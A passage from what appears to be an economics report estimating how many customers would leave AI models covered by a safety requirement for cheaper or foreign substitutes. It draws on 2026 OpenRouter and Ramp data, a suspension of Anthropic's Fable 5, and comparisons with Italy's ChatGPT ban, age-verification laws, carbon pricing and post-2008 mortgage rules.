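Habit and misunderstanding are less dependable reasons for buyers to stay with an expensive model. Some companies don't know that a cheaper model has caught up, and others wrongly believe that using an open model makes their private data public, when they could run it on their own servers and keep the data inside the company. A noticeable price rise could prompt such a company to look at its options for the first time and discover that it has been overpaying. It would then respond much more strongly than an elasticity estimated from ordinary price changes suggests. A tax too small to notice wouldn't have this effect, which is another reason to be wary of using one elasticity for taxes of every size.

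### Which customers care most about price

Anthropic's Economic Index report argues that capability matters more to businesses than cost. Among Anthropic's API customers, typical computing tasks cost over 50% more than typical sales tasks but account for far more use. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and the comparison doesn't test it well. A business may spend more on fixing software because that work is worth more to it, and it could still leave if the price went up.

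Customers differ in what they are willing to pay. Demirer and colleagues found that people working on search engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens in late 2025, while those translating text paid $0.17. Translators mostly used less capable models already. If a requirement covered these cheap models, it would probably drive away a larger share of translators than of customers who choose a model for its ability. As with lost performance, it makes sense to estimate the response separately for each large group of customers.

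Price seems to have become more important to buyers since then. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that customers lately seemed much more interested in price, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were under pressure to justify charging more than their Chinese competitors. OpenAI cut Luna's list price by 80%, which suggests that it expected customers to respond, although it attributed the cut to more efficient computing.

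The saving from a switch now depends heavily on which substitute a customer chooses. Taboga compares what it cost to run the same set of tests on several models in July 2026:

| Model | Type | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $640 |

This is a better comparison than the price per token because some models use many more tokens than others for the same job. Kimi K3 cost 70% less per token than Fable 5 but only 57% less for the whole set of tests. It also ran at less than half Fable 5's speed, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions when demand exceeded its capacity. GLM-5.2 was 87% cheaper than Fable 5, though less capable, and the closed Grok 4.5 was cheaper still.

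With a 2% tax on Fable 5, switching to Kimi K3 would save a customer 57.6% instead of 56.7%. A customer who had already compared the two and stayed with Fable 5 would be unlikely to leave over one more percentage point. But one who had never compared them might leave as soon as something prompted it to look, such as a letter announcing the price rise.

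## Tracing where buyers go when they leave

A customer who gives up a covered model can switch to another covered model, use an open-weight model through a domestic hosting company, run an open-weight model on its own machines, buy access from a foreign developer, or do the job without AI. The diversion share, d, is the fraction of departing customers who choose the options outside the rule's reach.

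### Five destinations

| Destination | Part of the diversion share? | Who can filter or cut off the use | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another covered model | No | Its developer | A covered developer |
| Open-weight model on a domestic host | Yes, unless the rule also covers hosts | The host | The host, and sometimes the model's developer |
| Open-weight model run in-house | Yes, in practice | The customer | Suppliers of hardware |
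| Foreign developer's API | Yes, unless the rule reaches foreign sellers | The foreign developer | The foreign developer |
| No AI | No | Nobody needs to | Nobody |

Even when the government can't reach a model's developer, it can order a domestic host to filter requests or stop offering the model. Whether the law does so can change the diversion share, d, a great deal. Suppose that, of 100 departing customers, 40 choose another covered model, 25 a domestic host, 5 their own machines, 10 a foreign developer and 20 no AI. If the law doesn't cover hosts, d is 40%. If it does, and the hosts' customers stay with them, d is 15%.

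Customers of a domestic host may also help pay for the next foreign model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue.

In-house models are the hardest to regulate. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to its own model, developed from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Harvey, a legal software company that used to customise closed models, trained its newest model on top of Kimi K3. If a company runs such a model on its own machines, nobody else sees the requests, and a regulator would have to inspect the company to learn whether it filters them.

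Running a model in-house takes preparation, though. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes how a company has to choose a model, decide how to host it and test the results. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that the businesses most interested in open models are those in regulated industries that need to keep their data on site and those with enough traffic to worry about cost. Few small businesses would go to this trouble to avoid a slightly higher bill.

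A foreign developer's API is much easier to adopt. The developer can filter requests and close accounts, but it answers to a different government and keeps all the revenue. Individuals can just install an app. *Meet the American techies* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) cites an estimate of 86,000 American downloads of Kimi in the week after Moonshot launched K3, almost five times as many as the week before.

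### Chinese models on OpenRouter

Chinese open-weight models are the best-documented substitutes, because OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles. In the first half of 2025, American companies on OpenRouter sent 4.5% of their tokens to Chinese models. Park (2026), citing an investigation that CNBC published on 7 July 2026, reports that the share was at least 30% every week from 8 February and peaked at 46%.

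Later in July, Bloomberg put the share at roughly 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The same article gives an estimate of 63% for the first week of July, but Fortune (2026) calls 58% in mid-July a record. These figures can't both be right unless they were counted differently, so part of the apparent jump from 46% to 60% may also come from a change of method, though the share almost certainly rose.

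The autumn figures cover OpenRouter's customers worldwide. They come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). Token counts are in trillions.

| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Chinese models | American models | Chinese share |
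|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 48% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 50% |
| 2–8 November | 210 | 116 | not given | 55% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 53% |

In every row with both totals, more than a third of the tokens are unassigned. In the last row this is because the totals cover only the nine most-used models, and the earlier rows probably have the same limitation. The 53% is therefore a minimum, and American models certainly had more than the 9% that the last row implies.

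Chinese models can also gain share without customers leaving American ones, because a customer can add a Chinese model for a new job and keep using an American model for existing work. In the week ending 24 November 2025, all of OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens. A year later, three American models alone handled 19.2 trillion. Chinese models gained share by winning more than half of the new use.

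### Few businesses and little money

Spending records give a very different impression. Ramp, an expense platform, tracks what its American business customers pay for AI. It uses payments to model-serving platforms, which sell access to many developers' models, as a rough indicator of how many businesses use open-weight and Chinese models. Among businesses paying for AI, the share that paid such a platform was only 4.5% in January (Ramp, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 2026), 6.1% in July (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 6.4% in August (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 2026).

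Nearly all of these businesses kept their American suppliers, with 96.4% also paying OpenAI or Anthropic in June. Businesses buying AI for the first time still chose American companies. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that by October, 44.8% of all businesses in the data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, each up about a percentage point from July.

Ramp thinks its indicator overstates the use of open-weight models, because it includes businesses that use a platform only to reach closed ones. But the indicator also leaves out companies that download an open-weight model and run it on machines they already own.

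Ramp and OpenRouter can both be right, because a small number of companies account for most of the use. The median customer of a model-serving platform spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median business that buys AI. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. If a few hundred such companies move their routine work, token counts change a lot, but the number of businesses using each supplier hardly changes.

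The gap between share of tokens and share of spending is just as wide. In September, nearly 400 American business decision-makers answered a survey for Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the annual report of a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), which summarises the results, open-weight models rose over the previous year from 11% to 19% of these enterprises' tokens but fell from 6% to 4% of their spending on models. Chinese models received 89% of that open-weight spending.

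Price explains nearly all of the gap. Open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70. If open-weight models have 19% of the tokens, their share of the money should be

(0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) = 4%

OpenRouter's records show the same pattern. Programming is the largest category of spending on the platform, and in November Claude Opus 5.5 earned 22% of that category's revenue. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to 陈 (2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*). Asplund (2026, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*) estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese models took over more than half of its use.

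The break-even formula counts each job a customer gives a model as one system. Counting tokens overstates the number of systems that run cheap models, because an agent can work all night on one job, and agents now account for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. Counting dollars understates that number. Counting businesses misses any company that moves half its jobs and keeps its old supplier for the rest. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase did roughly this when it made two Chinese models the default for its engineers. Coinbase's AI spending fell by almost half while its token use kept growing, according to 凤凰网.

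### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government abruptly removed two American models from the market. The suspension resembles a natural experiment, an event that changes customers' options for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. If restrictions on American models push customers towards Chinese ones, usage data from that month might show it.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone that night.

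Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight GLM-5.2 within days. On 26 June, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that some federal agencies and companies had regained access to Mythos 5 by 1 July, and Fable 5 went back on sale that day.

Customers lost less than the headlines suggested, because Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most of its users could return to what they had used the week before. Mythos 5 had few customers because Anthropic offered its Mythos models only to selected organisations.

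Even so, several commentators expected Chinese developers to benefit. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, suggested the order might give open models a big boost. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told Chan and O'Brien that "restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor".

The next table compares usage before, during and after the suspension. The OpenRouter figures come from Pixelmind AI (2026), which cites CNBC, and from Fortune. The figures for Vercel, which runs a similar routing service, come from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. The rest come from Ramp.

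| Measure | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese share of all OpenRouter tokens | over 60% (May) | no figure | over 60% (August) |
| Open-weight share of Vercel's tokens | no figure | 28.4% (24 June) | 62% (22 August) |
| AI-buying businesses that pay a model-serving platform | 4.5% (January) | 5.8% (June) | 6.1% (July) |
| Businesses that pay Anthropic | 41.0% (May) | 42.4% (June) | 43.5% (July) |

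Most of these figures show no sign of a rush to Chinese models. Anthropic gained business customers in June, although its best model was unavailable for more than half the month. The share of businesses paying a model-serving platform grew by an average of 0.26 percentage points a month from January to June, and by 0.2 to 0.3 points a month in July and August. Monthly averages could hide a brief jump in mid-June, but a lasting one should be visible.

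A large effect was never very likely, because few people used the suspended models even when they could. In the month after Fable 5 returned, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, Ramp found. American models of all kinds had about 30% of OpenRouter's tokens that summer. Suppose that all of those tokens were Anthropic's, that Fable 5's share of them was 6%, and that every one of its users switched to a Chinese model. The Chinese share would have risen by

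0.06 × 30% = 1.8 percentage points

The true effect on OpenRouter was probably much smaller, because Anthropic had only part of the American total and its users had other American models to choose from. Fable 5 might have become more popular in June without the suspension, and the stricter classifier Anthropic added before the model returned may have put some customers off. But Fable 5's use would have had to be several times higher for the suspension to explain much of the change in market shares.

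### Trend, price and new models

Chinese models were already ahead on OpenRouter before the suspension. In the week ending 22 November, they handled more tokens than American models for the 30th week in a row, so the run began in the week ending 3 May, about six weeks before the directive. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reported an earlier lead in February. That may have been a brief peak or a count of only the leading models, because Asplund says Chinese models still accounted for a small fraction of the platform's use in March. Either way, the main shift to Chinese models came before 12 June.

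Some of the customers journalists cited as examples had also decided earlier. Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees that makes an AI assistant, had announced by 8 June that it was moving all its work from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4. In the announcement, which the investor Tunguz quotes, Lindy gave savings of millions of dollars as a reason. Its monthly AI bill had exceeded its entire payroll, according to 凤凰网, and the switch cut its cost of running models by about 95%.

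The price gap existed before, during and after the suspension. By Gordon's figures, a million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a saving of 93%. A customer willing to accept a weaker model had an obvious reason to switch regardless of what the Commerce Department did. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, told Chan and O'Brien that over 90% of users don't need Mythos or Fable and just need "something good enough".

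The effect of new releases is harder to separate from that of the suspension. GLM-5.2 came out while Fable 5 was unavailable, so any increase in the use of Chinese models in late June could be due to either. Z.ai used the suspension in its advertising, telling customers that frontier models could "suddenly become unavailable". But Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, so the wave of downloads that followed can't have been a direct response to Fable 5's absence.

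The same timing matters for Vercel, which has by far the largest change in the table. Its open-weight share was 28.4% twelve days into the suspension, about the same as its 29% for June as a whole. The share more than doubled over the next two months, and Fable 5 was on sale for all but the first week of that time. Tunguz finds that the use of open models generally jumps when developers launch new ones. Kharazian told Kulp that adoption of Chinese models has similarly spiked whenever a new one attracted attention.

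There is therefore little evidence that the suspension immediately drove large numbers of customers to Chinese models. A slower effect is more plausible. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. It recommends open-weight models as one protection against another cutoff. An organisation that took this advice in June might not finish moving its software until the following year. By then, cheaper and better models would also have given it reasons to move.

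Foreign customers would be the best place to look for that slower effect. The directive targeted them, and they have the most reason to fear another. If fear of losing access matters, foreign companies' use of open-weight models should have grown faster after June than that of similar American companies, which faced the same prices and new releases.

### Estimating the diversion share

The diversion share compares two changes, each measured against what would have happened without the requirement:

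d = (extra systems on substitutes) / (covered systems abandoned)

It is difficult to know what would have happened without a new requirement. Suppose a group of companies has 1,000 systems on covered models and 400 on substitutes. Without the requirement, they would still have had 1,000 covered systems, but their substitutes would have grown to 460. With it, they have 900 covered systems and 480 substitutes. They abandoned 100 covered systems and added 20 substitutes beyond the trend, so d is 20%. Somebody who ignored the trend would count 80 new substitutes and conclude that d is 80%.

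Substitutes grew so fast in 2026 that this mistake could easily be larger than the effect itself. To avoid it for the June suspension, researchers could match each account that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with a similar account that didn't. Both groups would have seen the release of GLM-5.2 and the same price gap, so a difference in their later use of substitutes would be better evidence of the suspension's effect. OpenRouter presumably has suitable records, and Ramp tracks daily token use for some of its customers.

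The choice of unit can also distort the result. At the average prices in Menlo's report, a company that moves a $100 job from a closed model to an open-weight one spends only about $19 on the substitute. Measured by spending, d would therefore be about 19% even if every departing customer had chosen an open-weight model. Counting tokens tends to overstate d, because customers often use a cheaper model more, and d can appear to exceed 100%. Following individual jobs avoids both problems but requires access to a company's internal records.

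Buyers who leave for their own model or a downloaded one are very hard to trace. When Thomson Reuters moved work from Claude to its own model, routing data could have shown at most that it stopped buying, which would look the same as giving up AI. Download counts are one way to look for such users. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. But download counts are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model a thousand times while another downloads it once and uses it for everything. Conversable Economist (2026), discussing a study by the research organisation RAND, notes that website visits don't capture this use either, because a downloaded model generates none.

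An estimate of d from the suspension would probably be too low for an ordinary safety requirement. The suspension affected only one developer, so customers could go to its closest American rivals. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic has 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. If customers leaving Anthropic split among the other suppliers in proportion to spending, 89% of them would go to OpenAI or Google. If a requirement covered all three companies, customers couldn't avoid the tax by switching between them.

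The customers also differ. People who lose access to the most capable model probably want the next most capable one, which is usually closed. Those who leave because of a price rise care more about cost, and the cheapest alternatives are mostly open-weight. The suspension was also short, and Anthropic promised to restore access quickly, so customers had a reason to wait that they wouldn't have under a permanent requirement.

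Until somebody tracks individual accounts, a range of about 10% to 50% seems reasonable for d. Calculations from Lisk's model gave 12% to about 50%. The lower end fits a typical business with a few subscriptions, which has probably never tried a Chinese model. The upper end fits a software company that already sends its requests through a router, because it can switch by changing a setting.

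## Comparing with leakage from other regulations

For a small tax t, customers replace a share of roughly ε·d·t of the covered systems with substitutes, where ε is the group elasticity and d is the diversion share. With the ranges given so far, 0.1 to 0.7 for ε and 10% to 50% for d, a 10% tax would displace between 0.1% and 3.5% of the covered systems. Nobody has yet measured the displacement caused by an AI safety requirement, but economists have measured it for other regulations, and their results help to show which parts of that range are believable.

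How well another market serves as a guide to AI depends on how difficult or expensive it is to switch to a substitute, how good the substitute is, and whether the government can still enforce the rule on buyers who switch. For example, a government can stop a lorry full of cement at the border, but not a downloaded model. The size of the burden also matters, and two of the four cases below involve rules that took a popular product away, a much heavier burden than a tax of a few percent.

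### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT because of how OpenAI collected personal data. The authority lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. As with the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could not keep access by paying more.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the ban's effect on programmers by comparing over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that these programmers had spent the two days finding a way around the ban. On the first working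 day, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9% higher that week.

The drop in output did not appear again when the same economists replaced this study with a larger one. The first result relied on releases, which are rare, with only about 2% of its users making one on a given day. The larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), followed more than 36,000 users over four working days before the ban and four after it, and found no significant change in overall output. Its margin of error allows for anything from a 4% fall to a 9% rise in the chance that a programmer produced something on a given day. Less experienced programmers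 became about 10% more likely to produce something at first, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period and reached a different conclusion. They tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks afterwards. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users. The overall results may be compatible, because Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a programmer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each one did. Both results could hold if programmers worked as often but finished less. The results for beginners are much harder to reconcile.

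Output in the longer study was about 8% lower in the first week, nearly normal in the third, and 7% lower in the fourth. A quick move to VPNs could explain the recovery but not the second fall. Many employers forbid VPNs, so some programmers probably had no access at work throughout. Investors seem to have expected real losses. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that the market reaction was about 9% worse for Italian companies more exposed to the technology than for those less exposed.

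Few Italians had another chatbot to turn to. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude as available alternatives, but according to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard reached the EU in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, too late for either to be a substitute. The most likely substitute was GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code. If many programmers had switched to it, output should have fallen less on projects in the languages it supports. Output fell by 5.2% on those projects and by 8.5% on others. The difference is within the margin of error, and Bonabi and colleagues see no evidence of substantial switching, but modest switching would produce the same pattern.

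The ban is therefore good evidence of how fast people look for a way around a rule, but it is weak evidence about the diversion share. An Italian programmer who lost ChatGPT today could choose among dozens of models. VPNs would also matter less for many safety requirements. They can get around a rule about where a company may sell a model, but if a requirement makes the developer change the model itself, a customer who uses a VPN to appear to be in Switzerland gets the same safeguards.

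### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring pornography websites to verify that visitors were adults, for example by checking a government-issued identity document. Another 24 states followed. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked visitors from nearly all of these states. Its biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, have a Czech parent company and ignored the laws. Visitors could therefore switch to a free substitute of similar quality, from a foreign supplier against which the states struggled to enforce their laws.

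*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) measured the response with Google search data. It compared each state that passed a law with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to match that state's earlier behaviour. Three months after the laws, searches were 51% lower for the main complying site, 48.1% higher for the main non-complying site, and 23.6% higher for VPNs. The results held up across 3,200 estimates that used different methods and comparison groups, and the published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same figures. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that VPN searches jumped 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed elevated for about 20 weeks.

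Search data can't show how many of the people who left the complying site went to its rival. Google reports interest in each term relative to that term's own peak, so similar percentages, such as a 51% fall for one site and a 48% rise for the other, may represent very different numbers of people. Google also assigns searches to states by internet address. When someone in Texas turns on a VPN, their searches disappear from the Texas figures, and they appear to have stopped searching.

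Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated*, avoided both problems. They had browsing records for a panel of about 550,000 American internet users, with the time spent on each site and a location that stayed the same when someone used a VPN. Before the blocks, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular pornography sites, including 2.39 minutes on sites that later complied. Those 2.39 minutes divided as follows:

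| Response | Minutes per week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued on complying sites, presumably through a VPN | 1.41 | 59% |
| Moved to non-complying sites | 0.49 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

The diversion share d implied by these figures depends on how VPN use is counted. If a visitor with a VPN still counts as a customer of the complying site, the site lost 0.98 minutes and half of that went to substitutes, so d is 50%. If using a VPN counts as escaping the rule, 1.90 of the 2.39 minutes escaped, so d is 79%. The range suggested for AI tops out at about 50%, well below 79%.

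The effects settled after the first week and were about the same two months later. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, close to the fall in searches for it. Time on non-complying sites rose by only about 21%, less than half the rise in searches for the largest of them, probably because newcomers search for a site while regular visitors already know the address.

Nearly half of all viewing had been on non-complying sites from the start, which limited the laws' effect more than movement between sites did. The AI equivalent would be customers who were already using substitutes before a safety requirement began. They add to the number of unsafe systems that the requirement fails to remove, but they are not leakage.

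Brown and colleagues could not see private browsing, 87% of their devices were desktop computers, and their panel had no minors, whom the laws were meant to protect. They also inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on blocked sites. These limitations make the exact shares uncertain, but the researchers found both circumvention and substitution in every group they examined.

People who chat with an AI model in a browser are in a fairly similar position to these visitors. They have no contract to replace or software to rebuild, and a foreign app may be free. Most business customers are in a very different position. Losing access to Pornhub is also a much bigger burden than a 2% increase in a bill.

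### Carbon prices and factories

The term "leakage rate" comes from climate policy. A carbon price makes a factory pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. If only some countries have a carbon price, production may move to the others, and the rise in emissions there offsets part of the cut in the countries that have one.

Before economists had much data, they predicted leakage with models of world trade. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) collected estimates of the leakage rate from 25 modelling studies. They averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%. A negative rate is possible because a carbon price encourages cleaner technology, which other countries then adopt.

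Studies of what actually happened have mostly found less leakage. In 2005, the EU introduced its Emissions Trading System, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. *The Impact of the EU Emissions Trading System on Competitiveness* (Verde, 2020) surveyed the statistical studies and found no evidence of widespread effects on competitiveness. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change* (Colmer et al., 2024) compared French manufacturers covered by the system with similar ones outside it, using data from 1996 to 2012. The covered firms cut their emissions by 14–16% with no detectable fall in economic activity. They had invested in cutting emissions, and the study found no sign that they had outsourced production to unregulated firms or markets.

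Other data do show some leakage. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* (Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues) covers aluminium, cement and steel plants in 140 countries. These industries are among the most likely to lose business to foreign rivals, and the paper roughly estimates that leakage through trade offset around 13% of the domestic emissions cuts. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu) found that when a country tightened its climate policy without others doing the same, the emissions from producing its imports rose. Chen and colleagues also report evidence that the EU's system caused firms to shift investment abroad, which takes longer to appear than a change in trade.

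The models seem to have predicted too much leakage, but by less than it appears. Many of them include leakage through energy prices. When Europe burns less coal, coal gets cheaper and other countries burn more. A comparison of French firms can't detect that, and it could also miss a moderate amount of outsourcing. If the French firms cut emissions by 15% and the leakage rate was 27%, only about 4% of their original emissions moved abroad.

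The burden was also light. The average carbon price that Teusch and colleagues calculated for their plants rose from $1.40 per tonne to roughly $10, and the EU gave industry many of its permits for free. A light burden explains why few factories moved, but it doesn't by itself explain a low leakage rate, because it also leads to smaller emissions cuts at home. In the modelling studies, higher carbon prices went with slightly lower leakage rates.

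Coverage made a much clearer difference. Chen and colleagues found that predicted leakage was about five percentage points lower when a scheme covered an extra 10% of world emissions. In one study they reviewed, predicted leakage through trade fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. Anti-leakage measures such as border charges on imports were associated with a reduction of about nine points. The finding on coverage is consistent with the calculation from Lisk's data, in which exempting a tenth of closed-model use roughly quadrupled the movement to substitutes.

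Like an AI safety requirement, carbon pricing adds a modest cost for businesses that find it expensive to switch, and their Chinese competitors don't face the same cost. In both cases, technology that makes compliance cheaper can also help by spreading to unregulated businesses. For example, Anthropic has published its method for making filters cheaper, and an unregulated developer could copy it.

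But there are two reasons to expect more leakage from AI regulation. First, a company can download a model in an afternoon, whereas cement is heavy to ship and a steel plant takes years to build. Second, an AI requirement can impose audits and delays even on developers whose systems were already safe, whereas a factory pays less under a carbon price if it emits less.

### Home loans after the financial crisis

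After 2008, American regulators made mortgage lending more costly for banks. Shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits, escaped many of the new rules, and their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) examines how much of this growth was due to regulation. Online lending was improving over the same years, so shadow banks would probably have gained customers even without the new rules.

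To separate the effects of regulation and technology, Buchak and colleagues used four changes that affected some parts of the country more than others. Banks had to hold more capital, faced tougher treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, and faced more lawsuits over past loans. One federal supervisor also closed and handed its banks to another. Banks withdrew from the markets where their burden had grown, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. Using a model of the lending market, the researchers attribute roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reports up to 55% and 35% from a 2017 draft, so the split depends somewhat on how the researchers built the model.

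The 60% of shadow banks' growth attributed to regulation amounts to much less than 60% of banks' customers. Suppose, for illustration, that shadow banks' share of loans rose from 25% to 50%. Regulation would then account for 15 of those 25 percentage points, which is a fifth of the 75% that banks had at the start. λ·d would therefore be 20%, still almost six times the highest figure that the AI ranges give for a 10% tax.

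Online shadow banks charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest than other lenders, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. Borrowers seem to have accepted the higher rate in exchange for better service. AI customers might also pay more for another system if a safeguard blocks their work. For example, a drug company that can't use Fable 5 for molecular design may care very little whether the alternative costs more.

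Shadow banks could replace banks only in part of the market. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) found that shadow banks took over loans that are easy to sell, but not loans that a lender has to keep and finance itself. According to Chicago Booth, the online lenders among them relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that support the market for standard mortgages. Open-weight models have similar limits, since they suit routine work best and many of their users depend on a hosting company.

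The mortgage researchers' method could also help separate the causes of Chinese models' growth in 2026. A filter that blocks biology requests burdens drug companies far more than law firms. If drug companies' adoption of open-weight models then sped up more than law firms' did, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the filter's effect.

### When displacement is fast and large

| Case | Burden | Ease of switching | Measured displacement | Time taken |
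|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Loss of one chatbot for four weeks | VPNs easy at home, often forbidden at work; few rival chatbots | Tor bridge use up about 9%; no clear move to Copilot | One working day |
| Age verification | Loss of the largest site; identity checks on some others | Very easy | 21% of time on complying sites moved to other sites, and 59% continued through VPNs | About a week |
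| Carbon pricing | Roughly $10 per tonne in heavy industry, with many free permits in the EU | Slow and expensive | None found among French firms; about 13% of cuts offset in heavy industry | Years |
| Mortgage rules | More capital, lawsuits and supervision for banks | Easy for standard loans | About 60% of the growth in shadow banks' share | Up to eight years |

Displacement was fastest where a rule took away a product and the alternative was free and easy to reach online. People found a VPN or a rival site within days. Mortgage borrowers could also switch easily, but shadow banks needed years to build up their lending. There was little displacement even after several years where the customer or producer had to rebuild something expensive, such as a factory.

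Predictions of carbon leakage were too high. Regulation cost firms little compared with moving, and they could reduce that cost by investing. Both conditions hold for many AI developers and their business customers. A forecast that a requirement for documentation and filters will drive away a tenth of business customers within a year should therefore include a reason why AI customers would move so much more readily than manufacturers did.

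The comparison suggests more leakage among two other groups. For people who use a free or inexpensive chatbot, a safeguard that blocks what they want is more like the age-verification laws than a carbon price, so a diversion share of 50% or more is plausible. Biology and cybersecurity firms that can no longer use a model also face something close to a ban. They would probably take months to leave because they have software to rebuild, but paying a little more wouldn't let them use the model again.

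None of the measured leakage rates is above one. Even if every VPN user counts as having escaped, the age-verification laws reduced viewing on complying sites by more than they increased it elsewhere. But the same share of departing customers can do more damage in AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide is equally harmful wherever a factory emits it, while an AI customer may leave a safe system for an unsafe one. Suppose that 5% of customers leave, half of them choose substitutes, and 80% of the substitutes are unsafe. If 10% of covered systems were unsafe to begin with, the leakage rate is

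0.05 × 0.50 × 0.80 / 0.10 = 20%

If only 2% were unsafe, it is 100%, although exactly the same number of customers left.

The timing in these cases also affects when to measure leakage. Customers who reach models through a router could switch in the first week, while a bank might wait for its contract to end. A study after three months would count the first group but miss the second. In slides on their mortgage research, Buchak and colleagues note that the largest shadow banks left the market immediately after the crisis, before the sector's share began to grow again. Anyone who had measured in the first year could have concluded that lending wasn't moving to shadow banks.

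## Judging how unsafe the substitutes are

The example with a leakage rate of 20% assumed that 80% of the substitutes were unsafe. This share, u₁, matters as much as the number of customers who leave. If only 40% of the substitutes were unsafe, the leakage rate would be 10%.

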